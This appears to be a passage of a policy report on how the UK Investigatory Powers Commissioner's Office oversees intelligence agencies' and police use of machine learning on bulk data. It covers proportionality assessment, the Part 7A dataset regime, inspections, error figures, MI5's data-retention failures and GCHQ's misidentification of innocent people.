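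The 10,090 records flagged in the invented example might go straight to a second model that maps each person's contacts. If each person has 50 contacts and few overlap, the second model would examine about half a million people, nearly all of them because of the first model's mistakes. If the agency also used the flags as examples of relevant records when it retrained the first model, more than 99% of those examples would be wrong. A person checking the flags before either step would prevent much of this. The panel asks whether human judgement is involved whenever a result triggers more collection or another AI tool.

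Janjeva and colleagues warned that existing assessments proceed case by case and can miss the cumulative effect of connected systems. They suggested that organisations count the automated systems they use, track the growth in the data they process, and map how the systems feed one another, including across organisations. The Aid includes a question about chains of systems but has no equivalent of that map, so an agency could answer the question honestly for twenty models and still not know how many of them had handled the same person's data.

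### Why the Aid binds no one

No authority has to use the Aid, and the panel says its questions have "no correct or incorrect answers", so an agency could give weak answers to all of them and still proceed. The panel explains that not every question applies in every context, so the questions can only guide people towards the relevant factors. In 2022 it similarly described balancing as a judgement and left decision-makers free to depart from its guidelines. The panel's legal role is also only advisory. "We don't set policy. We don't set views," Calder told Computer Weekly.

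Janjeva and colleagues also declined to give a verdict of "proportionate" or "not proportionate". They wanted closer internal scrutiny of riskier proposals, and they noted the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's warning that describing a failure as a risk does not excuse an actual breach of the law. A pass mark could encourage that mistake if staff treated a good score as legal protection.

These are good reasons not to prescribe answers, but weaker reasons not to require any. IPCO could tell authorities to answer the relevant questions in writing and still leave the judgement to them, much as it has made them state the period that a request for stored messages covers. Written answers would also give Judicial Commissioners something to test. The Commissioners already ask for more information when an application leaves them unsure, and they sought outside clarification in 93 cases in 2024, according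 to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*.

Even compulsory answers would depend on officials being candid. Janjeva and colleagues cite research suggesting that officials may shape an advance assessment to reinforce what they already believe. The panel has legal powers to demand documents and information but has never used them, and Calder described its relationship with the agencies as one of trust. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International disagreed, telling Computer Weekly that "we must verify, not trust alone". She was referring to MI5, which knew for years that it was mishandling data and did not tell its overseers. The panel could not do all of that verification itself, because its members are each contracted for only 20 days a year.

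## Machine learning on bulk data, retention and inspection

IPCO's most specific published legal view on machine learning is in paragraph 3.6 of its 2024 annual report. It concerns whether the intelligence agencies may use the lighter regime for low-privacy datasets when they want the data to build and test models.

### The lighter regime

This regime forms Part 7A of the Investigatory Powers Act. *Bulk personal dataset authorisations* (2024), the text of that part, requires an agency deciding whether a dataset qualifies to consider all the circumstances, particularly factors such as the nature of the data and how far the people concerned have made it public. The code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), gives a collection of professionally edited news articles as an example.

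An ordinary bulk personal dataset needs a warrant with the double lock, but no minister takes part under Part 7A. The head of the agency, or someone acting for the head, authorises each dataset, and a Judicial Commissioner normally has to approve the decision first. The agency doesn't need that prior approval if the dataset belongs to a category that a Commissioner has already approved, or in urgent cases, when it must seek approval afterwards. If a Commissioner had approved a category for news archives, for example, an agency could add new archives without seeking a Commissioner's approval for each one. Shortly before the regime began in October 2024, the agencies showed IPCO some draft categories, and IPCO raised concerns about the definitions.

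The code also gives an agency three months to examine a new dataset and decide how to authorise it, or six months for data created abroad. The agency may not use the data for investigations during that time, but it may delete records until most of the rest concern people of potential interest. The remaining data then needs no bulk authorisation. If an agency used a model to choose which records to keep, the model's accuracy would affect whether the safeguards applied. A model whose flags were wrong 99 times in 100 would leave records mostly about irrelevant people, which should still count as a bulk personal dataset.

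### Paragraph 3.6

The government's consultation draft of the code, *Bulk Personal Datasets*, suggested that an agency's plans for the data may be relevant to the privacy test. IPCO quotes the draft's example of "using data for capability development, such as building and testing machine learning models".

The Act requires the agency to consider all the circumstances, including how it intends to use the dataset. The intended use can therefore matter even though the test concerns the nature of the dataset, which a new use doesn't change. The government's position also makes some practical sense, because engineers testing a translation tool usually have no interest in who wrote the sentences.

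IPCO agreed that use is relevant, but did not agree that building or testing a model necessarily indicates a low expectation of privacy. It wrote that the use "might actually suggest the contrary", depending on what the model is for.

Suppose an agency downloads five million public restaurant reviews with the reviewers' usernames. It first uses them to train a language identifier, which learns the letter patterns typical of Polish or Turkish. The tool can then label a text as Polish, as any Polish speaker could. The reviewers published their words for anyone to read, and this use reveals almost nothing more about them, so the case for a low expectation of privacy looks good.

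The agency then uses the same reviews to train a model that infers religion. The model uses remarks about halal food or Lent, and whether a reviewer never posts on Saturdays. The reviews are still public, but a man who praised a lamb dish would hardly expect the state to infer his religion from that. On IPCO's reasoning, this purpose could now weigh against finding that reviewers have a low expectation of privacy. If the dataset failed the test, the agency would need an ordinary warrant with the double lock.

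The second model could also affect people who never wrote a review, because the agency might run it on intercepted emails. The Part 7A test concerns only the people in the dataset. The agency would have to consider everyone else when it decided whether running the model on those emails was proportionate.

A broad category could hide the difference between the two models. If a Judicial Commissioner had approved the category "public reviews for capability development", both models would fall within it, and no judge would need to be told about the second. IPCO says a Judicial Commissioner must be satisfied that any category authorisation in this area has "appropriate parameters", but it has not published what those would be. One obvious limit would be to exclude models that infer sensitive facts about individuals.

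Paragraph 3.6 gives a view on how to apply the test but does not rule on any dataset, and IPCO said it would keep the matter under review. It still carries more weight than most of what IPCO has published on AI, because Judicial Commissioners have to apply the test it interprets.

### Campaigners' objections

Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* makes four objections to the draft code for Part 7A. The group argues that the categories of low-privacy data are too unclear, and that the draft's account of sensitive data conflicts with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. It also argues that the draft is inconsistent, because it describes sensitive information as highly unlikely to appear in such datasets but later acknowledges that it may. Finally, it objects that the government introduced machine learning through a code rather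 than legislation.

IPCO's own concerns about the draft categories partly support the first objection. The last objection is partly right. Parliament has to approve a code, and the Act's reference to all the circumstances gives the machine-learning passage some legal basis. But the Home Office encouraged the agencies to have regard to the draft codes from October 2024, before the consultation had ended or Parliament had voted. Leveson raised concerns about this, though he accepted that the Home Office had strong operational reasons and that the decision was the government's.

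Privacy International also considers any use of personal data for machine learning a substantial interference with privacy. That seems too broad for the language identifier, and IPCO's approach of looking at purpose accounts better for the difference between the two models.

### Datasets that other organisations hold

The double lock for datasets that stay with another organisation, such as a company, is in Part 7B and took effect in April 2025. The Home Office's code of practice, *Third party bulk personal datasets*, sets out the procedures to follow before an agency examines such data. An agency needs a further authorisation to keep a bulk dataset that it finds during an examination.

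IPCO has warned that an application may have to leave a great deal uncertain, because an agency often knows little about data it doesn't hold. It has also warned that, after approval, auditing the searches may be technically impossible or, for security reasons, highly undesirable. For example, if MI5 searched a company's database of phone locations and the company logged the searches, the company's staff might learn whom MI5 was interested in. Without the log, inspectors would have no independent record to compare with MI5's account.

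Automation would make this worse because an officer might search for a few names in an afternoon, while software could run thousands of searches and use each result to choose the next. IPCO promised to return to the problem of auditing Part 7B in its 2025 report.

### How inspectors check bulk processing

IPCO can look more closely at systems that the agencies run themselves. IPCO's *Bulk powers* page describes how its inspections changed between 2018 and 2020. In 2018, two senior judges and a team of inspectors visited each agency twice a year. Before each visit, the agency sent a list of authorisations and casework, including internal approval documents, and the inspectors chose which to examine further.

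This method depends on a complete list and gives the agency time to prepare. In 2019, at their first full inspection of GCHQ's hacking powers under the Act, inspectors again chose some cases in advance. They also had direct access to the IT systems that staff used to request and approve operations, and picked more cases from these. They made sure the cases came from different parts of the agency.

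In 2020, IPCO also began examining in detail the search criteria the agencies use. In 2018, the European Court of Human Rights criticised the UK's earlier interception regime in *Big Brother Watch and others v UK*, partly because independent oversight of selectors and search criteria was inadequate. The change lets inspectors examine choices about automated selection that the warrant leaves to agency staff.

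In 2024, members of the Technology Advisory Panel joined some inspections. IPCO also began using its Scope of Interest in AI in discussions with authorities, and reorganised the Judicial Commissioners' duties so they could support inspections more.

### What inspectors can learn about a model

Suppose GCHQ used a model to score phone numbers collected in bulk and showed an analyst the 200 with the highest scores. Inspectors could tell whether staff had followed the rules by checking the warrant, the operational purpose, the analyst's reasons for opening each record and the approval for using the model. They could also count how many of the 200 led to anything useful, which would give some idea of whether the model worked.

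Inspectors would learn less from the model's search criteria than from an ordinary selector. An ordinary selector is the phone number itself, so an inspector can ask why it is on the list. If the criterion were a model score above 0.9, for example, an inspector could ask who chose 0.9, but couldn't tell from that threshold why one phone scored 0.93 and another 0.4. Direct access to the approval system wouldn't help, because it records people's decisions, not the model's calculations.

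Even the developers of a large neural network usually can't explain a particular result by reading its internal numbers. Inspectors could still learn a lot by testing it, for example by changing one feature of a record to see whether the score changed, or by comparing error rates between communities. An agency that had given good answers to the questions in the panel's AI Proportionality Assessment Aid would already have much of this evidence. IPCO has not described running such tests itself.

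Records a model rejects are harder to check. In bulk interception, the system deletes most of what it doesn't select, so an inspector who arrives six months later can't find out whether the model missed an important message. Keeping a random sample of rejected messages would solve this, but the agency would hold private messages that it had no other reason to keep.

### Automated selection in the annual reports

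Readers can rarely use IPCO's published findings to follow automated selection at one agency from year to year. Until 2022 its annual reports had separate chapters for different authorities. The 2023 report combined MI5, MI6, GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence in one chapter, and the 2024 report is arranged by theme. IPCO made the changes to reduce repetition and make the reports easier to read, and it says it has not weakened its inspections. The inspections chapter of the 2024 report has no section on bulk interception or automated selection.

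The error figures say more about the bulk powers. They show these totals for 2024:

| Type of error | MI5 | MI6 | GCHQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bulk personal datasets | 113 | 6 | 1 |
| Bulk interception and bulk hacking | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Bulk communications data | 13 | 0 | 5 |

GCHQ's 75 errors were up from 38 in 2023. IPCO attributed the increase in GCHQ's bulk interception errors to better reporting by staff and more internal reviews, and found no sign of greater intrusion or of data being kept too long. As with MI5's dataset errors, the figures partly depend on how hard an agency looks for mistakes, so they are a poor basis for comparing the agencies' conduct.

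IPCO's current published error figures don't show whether a person or software, such as an automated selection tool, caused an error. IPCO used to count systems errors separately, and recorded 13 at MI5 in 2019 and 13 at GCHQ in 2020. Since 2023 it has counted them under other headings, such as the power involved.

Secrecy also limits what IPCO can report. The agencies need a specific warrant to keep a bulk dataset that includes health records, and the case for it must be exceptional and compelling. IPCO can't publish whether they have ever used this power, only that it has found no breach of the safeguards. So if IPCO has published no finding about a model, that is weak evidence that the agencies don't use one.

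### Keeping and deleting data

MI5's failures over stored data became public in 2019. In May the then Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, told Parliament that MI5 had reported compliance risks in a computer environment where it kept material obtained under warrants. Documents that emerged in June in a case brought by the campaign group Liberty showed that Sir Adrian Fulford, Leveson's predecessor as Commissioner, considered MI5's handling of the data undoubtedly unlawful. MI5 lacked adequate controls on things like copying and deletion, but ministers and judges had approved warrants on the understanding that it had them. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2023 that the unlawful retention went back to late 2014.

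The double lock had not detected this because the applications were misleading about what happened to the data afterwards. The same could happen with a model if an application described the model's safeguards and nobody checked that they worked.

Smaller failures have continued. After MI5 found that it still had access to a covert camera whose authorisation had ended, it reviewed its other cameras and reported ten more cases to IPCO. In these cases, cameras had kept taking still images after the authorisation ended, or MI5 had been slow to cancel the authorisation. MI5 restricted access to the images and marked them for erasure.

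In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to review their removable media, such as USB sticks and laptops. Both were unable to find a considerable number of devices, some of which may have held top secret material. Most of the missing devices were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO blamed poor systems for recording who had taken and returned them, and noted that the agencies had since tightened their procedures.

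By the 2025 report, IPCO was "very concerned" about GCHQ. Martin reported in October 2026 that GCHQ estimated the number of lost devices to be "in the thousands", and that Leveson thought it still did not understand clearly enough how many were lost, where they were or whether it could recover them. Some may contain data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. IPCO did not allege that any had reached an adversary. A GCHQ spokesperson attributed the problem to poor records, not lost items, and said the agency had dealt with all the recommendations. GCHQ has reportedly completed a full audit since then, but it is unclear whether the audit established how many devices are missing.

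Police forces have similar weaknesses. IPCO and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, jointly assessed forces between August and October 2024. They found good security but poor governance, too little training, and no internal audits or data protection impact assessments for covert material. Forces that had brought in senior records specialists did better. IPCO has widened its inspections for 2025/26 and told chief officers to be ready to produce impact assessments and records of how they process data. Inspectors could also use such records to see which AI tools a force runs on covert material.

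The police may soon use a wider variety of systems. In July 2024 the Home Office told IPCO that it would not build a central replacement for the ageing system that law enforcement agencies use to manage intercepted material, so the agencies must develop their own. IPCO accepts that several systems could work but called the lack of a coherent plan unacceptable.

A machine learning model can also retain information after an agency deletes the dataset it learned from. A language model trained on private messages may be able to reproduce some of them word for word. The code for Part 7A already allows for the time it may take to delete a dataset from analytical systems. An inspector who confirmed the deletion would still need to ask which models the agency had trained on the data and whether it had kept them.

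### The GCHQ misidentifications

IPCO's 2025 report also describes how an unreliable method of target discovery led GCHQ to misidentify selectors "in a small number of cases". According to Martin, innocent people were suspected of involvement in terrorism-related crime. Officers stopped five of them at ports or airports under counter-terrorism powers, detained them, downloaded the contents of their devices and took their biometrics. Martin does not say that the method used AI.

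The cause was an internet application that IPCO did not name. Relatively few people use this class of application, and it worked in an unusual way that GCHQ did not know about. IPCO did not explain how this misled GCHQ, but Martin suggests the application may have routed traffic through other users' devices. If so, a suspect's messages might have passed through a stranger's phone, and the records would have made the stranger look like the suspect's contact.

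IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem, and that it acted to limit the effects as soon as it knew. IPCO called the impact on those affected "highly unfortunate and regrettable", but added that "intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong". GCHQ declined to comment. IPCO has seen evidence that outsiders have not, so its view on foreseeability deserves weight. That view doesn't settle whether GCHQ or the police should have sought independent confirmation before the stops, which might have protected these people even if nobody could have predicted the fault.

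EconoTimes does not say what the four serious errors IPCO recorded for 2025 were, so it is unclear whether they included these cases. The classification matters because the Commissioner's duty to inform a person applies only to serious errors. The law defines an error as a public authority's failure to comply with a requirement of the Act or a code. If GCHQ followed every rule but the method was wrong, there may have been no error to report. The same would apply if an AI model wrongly flagged someone after its users had met every legal requirement.
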